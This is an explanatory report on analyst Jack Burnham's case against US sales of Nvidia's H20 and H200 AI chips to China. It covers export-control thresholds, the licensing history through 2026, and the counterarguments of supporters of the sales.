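# Jack Burnham on Nvidia's H20 and the sale of AI chips to China

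## Burnham, the H20 and the US decisions of 2025 and 2026

Jack Burnham is a senior research analyst in the China Program of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute that generally takes a hawkish line on China. According to FDD, he mainly researches China's military, emerging technologies, and science and technology policy. Since July 2025 he has argued that the United States should not let Nvidia, the American company whose processors dominate AI computing, sell its H20 chip to Chinese buyers. He later opposed selling them the more powerful H200 too.

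The H20 is a data center chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, with performance just low enough to avoid the export limits that the US government set in October 2023. The US government blocked sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, allowed them again that summer in return for a share of the revenue, and approved sales of the H200 in December. Very few of either chip have since reached China under license, partly because the Chinese government has discouraged companies there from buying them.

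### Training, inference and memory

AI developers use these chips for training and inference. In training, they build a model by using large amounts of data to adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. In inference, they run the finished model to answer requests. Both need compute, the processing capacity for training and running models, but the main limit on speed often differs. During training, a chip works through many pieces of text at once, so it uses each parameter many times per read from memory, and the limit is usually how fast it can do arithmetic. During inference, a language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the parameters from memory again for each token. The limit is then often memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory.

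A model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in 8 bits, fills 70 gigabytes. The H20 reads about 4 terabytes per second, so one pass through the model takes 17.5 milliseconds and a single user gets at most 57 tokens per second. The H100, the chip of the same Hopper generation that Nvidia sold outside China, reads about 3.35 terabytes per second, which limits it to 48 tokens per second. The H20 is therefore about 19 percent faster at this task, even though the H100 can do more than six times as much arithmetic. In April 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, cited a similar estimate from the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis, that the H20 is about 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference but much worse at the first, heaviest stage of training. The calculation here somewhat overstates the H20's advantage, because operators who serve many users at once share each reading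 of memory among them, and the more they do so, the more arithmetic speed matters.

### How Nvidia fitted the H20 to the limits

Before the H20, Nvidia had already modified its H100 chip to comply with the US export controls then in force. It announced the modified chip, the H800, in March 2023. According to IFP, the US government told Nvidia on October 23 of that year to stop exporting the H800 immediately, under new restrictions from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls. Nvidia developed the H20 in response to those restrictions.

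Under the October 2023 rule BIS measures a chip mainly by its total processing performance, or TPP: the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers used. IFP quotes a speed for the H20 of 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is

296 × 8 = 2,368.

The 16-bit speed of 148 trillion gives the same TPP of 2,368 (148 × 16). A chip needs a license for China if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters) is at least 5.92. A lower band covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 falls outside this band too, because its TPP is 32 points below 2,400 and its area of about 814 square millimeters gives it a density of about 2.9,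 which is below 3.2.

| | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | 296 | 1,979 | 1,979 |
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 | 15,832 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 96 | 80 | 141 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4.0 | 3.35 | 4.8 |
| Link to other chips (gigabytes per second) | 900 | 900 | 900 |

The H20's processing and link speeds are the figures IFP quotes. The other entries are commonly cited figures for the server versions of the chips, and they exclude the doubled processing speeds that Nvidia advertises for certain sparse calculations.

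The thresholds did not limit memory bandwidth. Nvidia could therefore give the H20 less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic performance but more and faster memory. In April 2025, IFP proposed that BIS add memory bandwidth to its criteria, arguing that developers had come to use inference in making models, for instance by using one model to generate training data for another.

### The license requirement of April 2025

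IFP also argued that the pending H20 sales were probably already illegal. A separate rule bars exporters from supplying chips for a "supercomputer" in China, which BIS defines as a system that can reach 200 petaflops (200,000 trillion operations per second) in single precision, or 100 in double precision, within 41,600 cubic feet. Each H20 can perform 74 trillion single-precision operations per second, so about 2,700 of them would reach the threshold. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered at least $16 billion worth, or some 1.3 million chips at roughly $12,000 each. To comply with the rule, they would have had to spread the chips over almost 500 separate clusters. IFP added that Tencent had probably broken the limit already, citing the company's published code as evidence that it had used H20s to train a large model.

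This is an inference from the size of an order and one company's code, and nobody had inspected a building. The arithmetic also slightly favors IFP's case because it uses the figure of 74 trillion, which is the H20's speed in a reduced-precision format called TF32. At the chip's ordinary 32-bit speed of 44 trillion, the threshold rises to about 4,500 chips. But to stay below it, the buyers would still have to split their chips among nearly 300 clusters, and companies that want to train large models have strong reasons to put their chips together.

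The government restricted H20 sales to China the same month. NPR had reported on April 9 that the administration was backing off a crackdown on the chip after a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's Florida club. Shortly afterwards, Nvidia disclosed that it needed an export license, granted case by case, to ship the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's quarterly filing of May 20, 2026, the requirement also applies to any other chip that matches the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed at which chips exchange data) or a combination of the two. The 2023 thresholds had not covered either kind of bandwidth.

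Nvidia first warned investors that the decision could cost it up to $5.5 billion. It ultimately took a $4.5 billion charge for excess inventory and purchase commitments.

### The summer reversal and the 15 percent

In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the US government had assured it of licenses for the H20. Burnham's writing on the chip starts with this reversal, which he opposed. Nvidia said the government began granting the licenses in August, but Fortune (2025) dated the first to July.

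In August 2025 the administration announced that Nvidia and its rival AMD could sell certain AI chips to approved Chinese buyers if the US government received 15 percent of the proceeds. The government published no regulation requiring this. Nvidia wrote in a filing that officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15 percent or more of the revenue from licensed sales. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, had told investors the same thing in late August.

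By then, Beijing was also working against the sales. American legislators had proposed requiring chips to have features such as location tracking, and the Chinese government responded by publicly asking whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities. Nvidia denied that it did. According to the company's May 2026 filing, Chinese authorities also encouraged customers to buy from domestic competitors and discouraged them from buying, importing or using Nvidia's data center products, including those designed to satisfy American rules. A Chinese agency has also endorsed efficiency standards for data center chips. If the government enforced them, they could shut out some Nvidia products even if Washington allowed their sale.

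Sales were correspondingly small. Nvidia booked no H20 revenue from China in the quarter that ended in July 2025. According to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November earnings call, H20 sales were about $50 million in the next quarter, and large purchase orders did not arrive because of geopolitical issues and stronger competition in China. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* reports about $60 million in H20 revenue under the August licenses for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. By comparison, Nvidia shipped $4.6 billion worth of Hopper data center products to China in the single quarter that ended in April 2025.

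Nvidia does not give the number of chips. At $12,000 each, the price IFP assumed for the earlier orders, $60 million would buy about 5,000 H20s. Chinese companies had reportedly wanted 1.3 million in the spring. The government's 15 percent share would have been about $9 million, but it is unclear whether the government collected it. Nvidia's description of the arrangement mentions that officials expected a share but does not mention any payment.

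### The H200

In December 2025 President Trump approved sales of the H200 to China in return for 25 percent of the revenue. Burnham opposed this decision too. Nvidia did not weaken the H200 for the Chinese market as it had the H20. The H200 matches the H100's computing speed, has more and faster memory, and has a TPP more than three times the 2023 threshold of 4,800.

BIS turned the approval into a rule in January 2026. Under the rule, BIS considers license applications for China case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, as the H200 does. The rule also limits an exporter's shipments of a given product to China to half the amount it sells to customers in the United States.

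The US government charged its 25 percent as an import tariff, although the chips were bound for China. Nvidia has its chips made abroad, mostly in Taiwan. Its license requires every H200 for China to be inspected in the United States first, and the tariff falls due when the chip enters the country, before it is shipped to the customer. This route matters in the legal dispute over the government's share because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. It also means that Nvidia pays the tariff first, and the company has warned that it may be unable to pass the cost on to its customers.

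The US granted the first H200 licenses in February 2026, for what Nvidia called "small amounts" and for named Chinese customers. As of its May filing, Nvidia had earned nothing from them and did not know whether China would let the chips in. The Information reported in *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, pressed his staff to speed up the approvals. Kessler told Congress on July 14 that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

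In August Beijing relented slightly. ByteDance and Tencent received H200s under import licenses that it grants case by case, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company's American license is understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of them have to stay outside mainland China.

Washington had meanwhile approved the sale of far more chips than either government let through. On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released BIS records of licenses from December 2025 to May 2026 for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", so they show what the administration was willing to sell but are no evidence of deliveries. The total is still hard to reconcile with Nvidia's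 "small amounts", even if AMD accounts for part of it. The committee singled out four Chinese companies, all on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military backing, according to the Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

### December 2026

Washington still licenses the H200 case by case, but Nvidia's November 17 forecast of $130 billion in revenue for the current quarter assumes no data center compute sales to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Congress has turned its attention to smuggling and to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. *Jensen Huang Returns as Nvidia CEO After Scandal-Plagued Exit* (Katz, 2026) reports that Huang resigned in a scandal and returned on November 23. *Nvidia stock soars 30% on Jensen Huang's return as CEO* (Ma, 2026)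 quotes Nvidia's board as saying that his reinstatement "poses no national security risk". On December 3 the Senate Banking Committee questioned him about the diversion of advanced chips to China, Nvidia's sales to the Singapore-based company Megaspeed, and his undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he conceded that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China but maintained that the company had complied with export controls. The committee has authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17. The administration has announced no change to the licensing of the H20 or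 the H200 in response to the affair.

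## Burnham's case against the sales

Burnham has made his case in five short pieces: three FDD policy briefs, an essay and an interview. He argues throughout that Chinese AI developers and the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, lack enough good chips, that American sales ease the shortage, and that the United States gains no lasting influence over China by selling. He is less clear about how much harm he expects the sales to do, especially in two pieces on the H200 that he published within two weeks of each other in December 2025.

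### The H20

On July 16, 2025, the day after Nvidia announced that it would resume H20 sales, Burnham and Miles Kershner, an FDD intern, called the decision a mistake in FDD's *Reversing Previous Restrictions, Washington Allows NVIDIA To Sell Advanced Chips to China* (2025). They argued that Chinese companies, despite large subsidies, could not make chips capable of training leading AI models and so relied on American suppliers. As evidence, they cited a public statement by DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, that US export controls were holding its models back.

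Burnham and Kershner made a similar claim about the PLA. China wants its forces to practice "intelligentized warfare", which means building AI into command systems and major weapons. They said PLA units had chosen not to buy Chinese chips because the chips performed worse, and that the military had bought chips designed by Nvidia, Intel and Xilinx (now part of AMD). They argued that H20 sales would therefore help China in the short term and give its companies time to reduce their dependence on imports.

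Burnham and Kershner's evidence that China was short of chips is mostly about training, but the H20 is weak at training and good at inference. They recognized its strength at inference, calling it "essential for AI deployment" because of its memory. But a shortage of training chips does not show a shortage of inference chips. IFP's points that inference is used in making models and that Tencent apparently trained on H20s would help their case, but they used neither.

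Burnham was more direct in an August 2025 interview for the Daily Caller News Foundation's *How Trump's China Chips Gambit Could Backfire*. He said the H20 was "the exact type of chip that is used for inference", that China was looking for that capacity, and that the chip would make Chinese models "more economically and militarily viable". This argument is better than the one about training because it does not depend on where the H20 ranks among Nvidia's products. The White House replied in the same article that the H20 is far from the most advanced American chip, which does not answer Burnham's point about inference.

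In the interview he also addressed the commercial cost of refusing to sell. He said the market for these chips is large and growing but "doesn't need" to include China, and that any short-term gain from selling there would bring lasting strategic and economic costs "once that intellectual property is lost". He did not explain how selling finished chips would lose it, and this is the weakest of his reasons for blocking the H20. A month later, FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) suggested some ways: Chinese firms would stockpile American parts, reverse-engineer them where possible, and acquire know-how from suppliers through joint ventures. But it also said that China can neither reverse-engineer leading American chips nor mass-produce comparable ones, partly because it lacks the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Chinese companies also had plenty of Nvidia's Hopper chips by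 then, so anyone who wanted to take an H20 apart had little need for the new licenses.

The July brief also gets the H100's export status wrong. Burnham and Kershner wrote that the H20's memory outclassed that of Nvidia's "previously export-compliant H100 line", but the Biden administration barred the H100 from China in October 2022, as *High Technology Competition* recounts. They probably meant the H800, a modified version with the same memory, so their comparison still holds. The commentator Gordon Chang, who quoted the brief in The Hill's *Selling US-made AI chips to China sacrifices America's global standing*, made the error worse by calling the H20 "significantly more powerful" than the H100, although the H100 is much faster at arithmetic.

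### The H200

President Trump announced the H200 decision on December 8, 2025. Two days later, in FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), Burnham called it a "pay-to-play scheme". He wrote that offering China the H20 had been a strategic mistake and that offering the H200 would be "an even graver error".

His first reason was the H200's performance, which he put at nearly six times that of the H20. By TPP the ratio is about 6.7, and MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth* also puts it above six. But the H200's memory bandwidth is only 1.2 times the H20's. For a single user of the 70-billion-parameter model described earlier, the upper limit would rise from 57 tokens per second to about 69. The H200 is much better than the H20 at training and at serving many users at once. Burnham objected to the H20 mainly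 because it would help China run AI models, but the H200 would also help Chinese labs build better ones.

He described those labs as short of computing power and forced into costly workarounds, such as running more chips for longer, using more energy, and turning to "parallel computing" (splitting a task among several chips). The last example is misleading, because developers everywhere split the training of large models among thousands of chips. The real effect of the shortage is that a lab with weaker chips needs more of them, and more electricity, to do the same job.

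Burnham wrote that the PLA had installed DeepSeek models in its military hospitals and was adding AI to autonomous weapons, including "robotic wolves" shown in an amphibious landing exercise in October. He wrote that American components had "partially fueled" the military's AI program and that the PLA was looking for domestic supplies. This was more cautious than the July brief, in which he and Kershner called the military "highly reliant" on American chips. He gave no figures in either brief for how many such chips the PLA has. A later report, *NVIDIA H200 AI Chips Slipped Past US Bans Into Chinese Military University* (Leong, 2026), is consistent with his concern, but it describes chips that got around the controls, so it provides little evidence about licensed sales.

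Burnham also objected to the bargain itself, which he called a long-term concession as well as a short-term one because it set a "deleterious precedent for future negotiations". If Washington relaxes a security control during trade talks, Beijing has reason to ask for more, even if China never buys a chip. Peter Mattis, president of the Jamestown Foundation, another Washington research group, had raised the same worry about the H20 in the Daily Caller News Foundation article.

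China had bought a few high-end chips by the summer of 2026. In remarks to Congress on July 14, Jeffrey Kessler of BIS played down the shipments. Burnham replied on July 16 in FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), arguing that even limited sales would help China's AI sector and its military by narrowing the quality gap between the domestic and American chips available to Chinese firms. Beijing had reportedly allowed Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance to buy H200s, and the Pentagon had identified Alibaba as a Chinese military company in June.

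Burnham wrote that the Chinese military "may" use each chip directly. Kessler had testified that BIS screened the buyers, refused some orders and required customers to accept inspections. Burnham answered that BIS had not specified what the screening involved, and that Kessler had not said whether any inspections had taken place. These are fair criticisms of the safeguards, but they are not evidence that any chips went to the military. A better reason to worry about small shipments is that if Beijing decides who may buy, it can send a few thousand chips to the labs hurt most by the shortage. MERICS describes such a policy, under which a few important developers may buy H200s while overall imports stay limited.

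Burnham also answered the argument that sales keep China dependent on American technology in the July 2026 brief. He called the purchases "a reversible measure" that relieves leading Chinese firms while China is "buying time" to move fully to domestic chips. Beijing can stop buying at any time, so Washington gains no leverage. He wrote this a month before ByteDance and Tencent received their H200s. FDD's *Bureau of Industry and Security* page, whose entries run to September 2026, lists nothing later by him on chip sales.

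Both of Burnham's H200 briefs describe the export rules imprecisely, though his argument does not depend on either error. In December 2025 he called the H20 "export-compliant", but Nvidia had needed a license to ship it since April, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *Key Takeaways from New BIS Restrictions on AI Chips to China*. In July 2026 he wrote that BIS had authorized H200 sales in December 2025, but BIS did not release its rule until January 13, 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

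### The argument in outline

Burnham has never set out his argument as a list of premises. For the H20 it comes to this:

1. Chinese AI developers and the PLA are short of good chips, and Chinese manufacturers cannot yet supply enough of them.
2. The H20 is well suited to inference, so it would help China put AI to commercial and military use.
3. Beijing intends to replace American chips as soon as it can, so sales create no lasting dependence.
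4. American chipmakers can find enough customers elsewhere.
5. The United States would therefore be helping a military rival for a short-term commercial gain, and should refuse to sell.

For the H200 he keeps the first and third premises, and nothing he wrote later suggests that he gave up the fourth. In place of the second he has three others:

- The H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20 and far better than any Chinese chip, so even small numbers would help.
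- Leading buyers have ties to the Chinese state and its defense industry, so the military may benefit.
- Relaxing a security control as part of a trade bargain encourages Beijing to demand more.

He concludes that selling the H200 is the worse mistake of the two.

The claims about shortage and dependence are in some tension. The further Chinese chips lag behind, the more American chips help China, but the longer China would have to keep buying them. Burnham's argument requires the gap to be wide now and to close later. This is consistent, but much depends on how long China takes to catch up, which Burnham does not estimate. If it takes two years, sales give Washington very little leverage, and refusing to sell imposes two years of shortage. If it takes ten, refusal does far more damage to Chinese AI, but sales would make Chinese buyers depend on American suppliers for a decade, which is roughly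 what supporters of the sales hope for.

### How much would the H200 help China?

On December 23, 2025, less than two weeks after warning that the H200 deal would strengthen China's military, Burnham gave a much milder assessment. In *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength*, an essay for The National Interest, Burnham (2025) wrote that the deal would "likely not have a fundamental impact on China's computing power" and that China "doesn't even want" the chips. Other opponents of the sale expected it to have a much larger effect. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) quoted Rush Doshi, a former National Security Council official, who called the export of American hardware "possibly decisive in the AI race".

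The essay and the briefs may be consistent, because a shipment of chips can ease the shortage at DeepSeek or Alibaba while barely changing China's total computing power. Burnham granted in the essay that the H200 would be an upgrade over domestic chips. If one lab received 5,000 H200s, they could do as much arithmetic as about 33,000 H20s, which could matter a good deal to that lab. But that is less than 3 percent of what the 1.3 million H20s that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered by the spring of 2025 could do.

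This works only if the shipments stay small. The Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, estimated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that if China imported three million H200s in 2026, its own chipmakers could not match the added computing power until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Burnham's prediction in the essay has held up so far because Beijing has let in so few chips, but it would have been a poor guide if Beijing had allowed its companies to buy freely.

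His statement that China does not want the chips is also too broad, because Chinese companies do want them. Burnham himself wrote of their "intense demand" for American AI components in FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations* (2026), a brief published in March. A week before his essay, Caixin's *Beijing's H200 Chip Dilemma* (2025) described ByteDance and Alibaba as reportedly making inquiries with Nvidia. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* found that authoritative Chinese commentary was divided, with some writers urging purchases to speed up AI development and others warning against dependence on a foreign supplier. It would be more accurate to say that Beijing does not want to rely on American chips and therefore limits what its companies may buy.

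The essay was mainly about politics. Burnham took the decision as a sign that China had become a peer of the United States, able to exert pressure without openly using its power. He thought Washington had given up a winning position because it feared a trade dispute. The Caixin commentary likewise called the approval a diplomatic victory for China and part of an exchange of "rare earths for chips", rare earths being minerals whose export China restricts. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, also thinks those restrictions frightened Washington into softening its technology policy. On this view, the concession does harm even if few chips are sold, which fits Burnham's warning about precedent in the December brief.

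The two December pieces are compatible only if the brief's claim is weaker than it seems. If the H200 hardly changes China's total computing power, then its benefit to the military must be modest and come through a handful of companies. It would also be hard to call the sale a worse mistake than the H20 on material grounds alone, so that judgment must rest in large part on the precedent. Burnham has not said which harm he thinks is greater. In July 2026 he went back to stressing the "immediate national security impact" of the chips themselves.

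### What he would do instead

In July 2025 Burnham and Kershner recommended stricter enforcement by the Commerce Department and continued restrictions on chip design software and manufacturing equipment. They also wanted Congress to set up screening of outbound investment so that American capital would not finance China's technology sector. In December Burnham recommended giving BIS more capacity to investigate violations and giving priority to buyers in allied and partner countries. He also suggested using the Genesis Mission, a federal program for AI in scientific research, to improve American open-source models, an area where he saw China gaining an advantage.

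His work on smuggling in 2026 made the enforcement proposals more specific. In the March FDD brief, he wrote that American law requires a license to export certain chips, but that Chinese firms operating in the United States can buy the same chips freely. He urged Congress to limit Chinese firms' access to the chips wherever the firms are located, to require sellers to check their customers more carefully, and to give BIS more resources to work with the FBI. In *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg*, an April op-ed in CyberScoop, he compared the $122 million the government spent on policing export controls in 2025 with the $2.5 billion in chips involved in a single smuggling case. He also urged the administration not to drop prosecutions in exchange for trade concessions from Beijing.

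By July 2026 he wanted Congress to go beyond the existing limits on manufacturing equipment and strengthen controls on critical machines that Japan and the Netherlands produce with American technology. This proposal follows from his view that China is buying time. If Chinese chipmakers can get the machines they need, they will eventually fill the shortage caused by withholding Nvidia's chips. Tighter equipment controls would delay that. Despite his criticism of the H200 sales, he asked Congress only to demand more oversight of them and did not call on it to revoke the licenses.

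## The case for selling, and the dispute over the government's share

Supporters of the sales agree with Burnham that Beijing wants to replace American chips, but they think a ban helps it do so by leaving Chinese chipmakers without foreign competition at home. Nvidia argues against a position Burnham shares with other opponents of the sales, but it does not appear to have answered him directly.

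In June 2025, two months after the government blocked the H20, Jensen Huang told CNN that "the goals of the export controls are not being achieved" and that the restrictions were pushing China to develop its own chips, according to Rogelberg's *Nvidia is nixing China from its financial forecasts* (2025). He was more guarded at the Senate hearing on December 3, 2026. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that the United States is best served "when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology" and that America should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. He did not ask there for more sales to China, and a strict cap on them would fit both principles. The committee was hostile anyway. According to Hendrix's transcript, its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, the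 door "must be slammed shut".

### How sales would hold back Chinese chipmakers

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made the fullest case for selling in December 2025, in ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong*. Its reasoning has four steps:

1. Chinese companies buy Nvidia's chips, so their money goes to an American company instead of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.
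2. Nvidia spends some of the money on research for its next chips.
3. Chinese developers keep writing software for Nvidia's chips, which makes it costly for them to switch.
4. Chinese chipmakers sell less and improve more slowly.

Burnham doesn't accept that the third step would create lasting dependence, so he also rejects much of the fourth. He also thinks American chipmakers can do without the revenue described in the first two steps.

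Burnham has a good case on revenue, since Nvidia's research does not depend on sales to China. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* argued in May 2025 that the US market alone is too small to pay for the next generation of products. But Nvidia now expects $130 billion in revenue in a single quarter without any data center compute sales to China. The $4.6 billion of Hopper products that it shipped there in the quarter ending in April 2025 would be 3.5 percent of that. A fully open market would be worth more. Chinese companies have reportedly ordered over 2 million H200s, which would cost $24 billion even at the H20's assumed price of $12,000.

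The part of the argument about software is stronger. Developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a platform with a large library of ready-made code and tools, and the common frameworks for building AI models work with it directly. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is built around Huawei's own framework, MindSpore. A company that moves from CUDA to CANN has to adapt its code and retrain its engineers, and afterwards it has little reason to move back. A ban could therefore do damage that outlasts it, because it would force Chinese developers to switch, and they would then be used to Huawei's software.

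Burnham answers that Beijing can stop the purchases whenever it likes. That is true of hardware, but software is harder to replace, and a company with years of CUDA code would lose time if Beijing ordered it to switch. Beijing may accept that loss, though. Castro (2026) writes in the ITIF article *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal* that Chinese authorities reportedly told state-funded data centers in November 2025 to use domestic chips.

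The fourth step assumes that Chinese chipmakers need the customers Nvidia would take from them. Phillips-Robins (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, describes the administration's hope that the chipmakers would lose revenue and the feedback they need to improve their products. He doubts that this plan would work well, because Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency long predates the chip controls and the Chinese government has signaled that it will make companies keep using Huawei's products.

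ITIF's own evidence is mixed. Its May 2025 article says American restrictions sped up Huawei, which lost access to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and moved production of its Ascend chips to mainland China. But by ITIF's account, Huawei started with the Ascend 910 in 2019 and had only a slightly better chip, the 910B, by 2022, which looks more like a delay. ITIF also lists Chinese state investment funds for semiconductors of 139 billion yuan in 2014 and 204 billion in 2019. Both came before the first AI chip controls of October 2022, so the controls did not create Beijing's determination, though they may have added to it.

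In its December article, ITIF argued that Huawei is a serious competitor because it links many weaker chips into one system. Huawei's CloudMatrix has 384 Ascend 910C chips, against 72 Blackwell chips in the Nvidia system it competes with. This makes Huawei a credible supplier for customers who have enough space and electricity. But Huawei must also make several times as many chips to compete, and China is short of chips because Huawei's output is limited.

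ITIF also claimed that China does not need the H200, because it has a surplus of computing power and about a quarter of the world's data center capacity, against 44 percent for the United States. This is hard to reconcile with the "strong demand" for H200s that ITIF reports in the same article. Data center capacity is also a poor measure of a country's supply of AI chips, in which the American lead is far larger. Phillips-Robins notes that Chinese developers consistently say a shortage of AI chips is the main thing holding them back.

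### "Fourth-best" chips

Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, told Fox News in July 2025 that China would make its own chips if it did not buy American ones. "You don't want China to become the world standard for AI chips," he said (quoted in Pan, 2025, *White House Adviser Defends Nvidia Chip Sales to China Amid Bipartisan Skepticism*). David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, likewise warned against handing Huawei the whole Chinese market. Administration officials also said the United States would keep its best chips for itself. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the H20 as Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip and told CNBC that he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology.

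Lutnick also tied the H20 to a trade agreement under which China would loosen its controls on rare-earth magnets. This argument for selling could hold even if sales never made anyone dependent, but Burnham thinks such bargains will encourage Beijing to ask for more.

A chip's rank in Nvidia's lineup matters less than officials suggest, because a chip can be well behind Nvidia's newest and still be better than anything a Chinese company could buy at home. In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) put the H200's processing power about 32 percent above that of Huawei's 910C and its memory bandwidth 50 percent above. They recommend judging exports against the best chips China can make in commercial quantities.

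By their figures, the 910C has a TPP of about 12,000 and a memory bandwidth of about 3.2 terabytes per second. The H20 has a fifth of that TPP but a quarter more bandwidth. The H20 would therefore pass a test based on processing power but fail one based on memory bandwidth, which matters most for the inference work that worried Burnham.

### Limited sales and the American lead

Phillips-Robins, then at the Carnegie Endowment, took a middle position in December 2025. He found the H200 decision "strategically baffling", because Trump seemed to have got nothing in return, but thought the number of chips mattered much more than which chips they were. A country needs a large stock of them to train new AI models, serve customers and run experiments. He cited public estimates that American companies would produce at least 20 times as many chips as Chinese companies in 2025, adjusted for performance,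 and at least 50 times as many in 2026.

IFP, whose figures he also used, expected China to buy more than 2 million chips in a year if nothing stopped it. That would cut the American lead in installed compute from over 10 to 1 to somewhere between 5 to 1 and 1.2 to 1. A couple of hundred thousand chips would help the companies that bought them but leave the lead largely intact, partly because many would replace chips that Chinese developers already smuggle in or rent abroad. The 879,000 chips Washington has licensed fall between these two amounts, although few have arrived.

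Licenses let the government control the number of chips sold, because the Commerce Department can limit how many each license covers, set an expiry date or revoke it. Phillips-Robins suggested holding back each approval until Beijing made progress on something Washington wanted. The administration had done something similar in the Middle East, where it announced sales of millions of chips in May 2025 but had approved only 35,000 six months later.

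Phillips-Robins and Tan turned this into a rule in April 2026, proposing that the United States keep a lead of about 8 or 9 to 1 in total compute, a little below the current one. They took the administration's wish to export as given, so their proposal is more advice on how to sell than a defense of selling. If the lead is now 10 to 1 and the American stock stays the same, China's could grow by 11 percent before the lead fell to 9 to 1, or by 25 percent before it fell to 8 to 1. They thought the existing cap, half of a product's US sales, was too generous because it could allow up to 2 million H200s. If Washington applied that cap to each new generation of chips, the overall lead would move toward 2 to 1.

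The lead is hard to measure. Phillips-Robins and Tan estimate that it is now between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants to stop sales whenever it falls below 10 to 1, so it is unclear from current estimates whether his rule would permit any. The administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. Mistakes would also have lasting effects, because chips stay in use for years. A cap is still better than no cap, but it would need a wide margin for error.

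Even a well-measured cap would not fully address Burnham's concerns, because he worries about who gets the chips as well as how many are sold. Phillips-Robins thinks it matters little which buyers are approved, because chips can change hands inside China. If he is right, China's military could get some of the chips even under a cap.

Phillips-Robins also warned that even capped sales by Nvidia might make Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan wonder why they should give up business with China for security reasons, as Washington has asked them to. He argued that taking customers from Chinese chipmakers would work best alongside tougher controls on the chipmaking machines they need, some of which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Burnham also wants tighter equipment controls, and ITIF backed the existing allied ones in May 2025, arguing that it is "easier to control the fishing rod than the fish".

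### Enforcement or new limits

The Megaspeed affair has shifted attention to proposals for stricter limits. Castro accepts that the United States should keep advanced chips from the Chinese military, but he argues for targeted enforcement, because broad restrictions would further weaken American chipmakers and give China the protected market it wants. He objects to three bills:

- The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to foreign use of American chips through cloud services. Castro thinks the concern is legitimate but fears that a broad law would burden ordinary cloud companies.
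- The AI OVERWATCH Act would require licenses for certain chips and give Congress notice of sales, which it could block by joint resolution. Castro says this would expose lawful sales to political uncertainty.
- The Chip Security Act would require security mechanisms in chips. Liz O'Bagy of TechNet, a technology industry group, objects that location tracking would raise costs and create privacy and security problems.

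Castro's worry about the AI OVERWATCH Act seems overstated. The president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to stop a sale he wanted.

Supporters of the bills made some progress in 2026. Rocco writes in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* that senators planned to add the AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security Acts to the annual defense bill, along with the MATCH Act, which would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment from foreign suppliers. In mid-November, Castro still described the first two as proposals.

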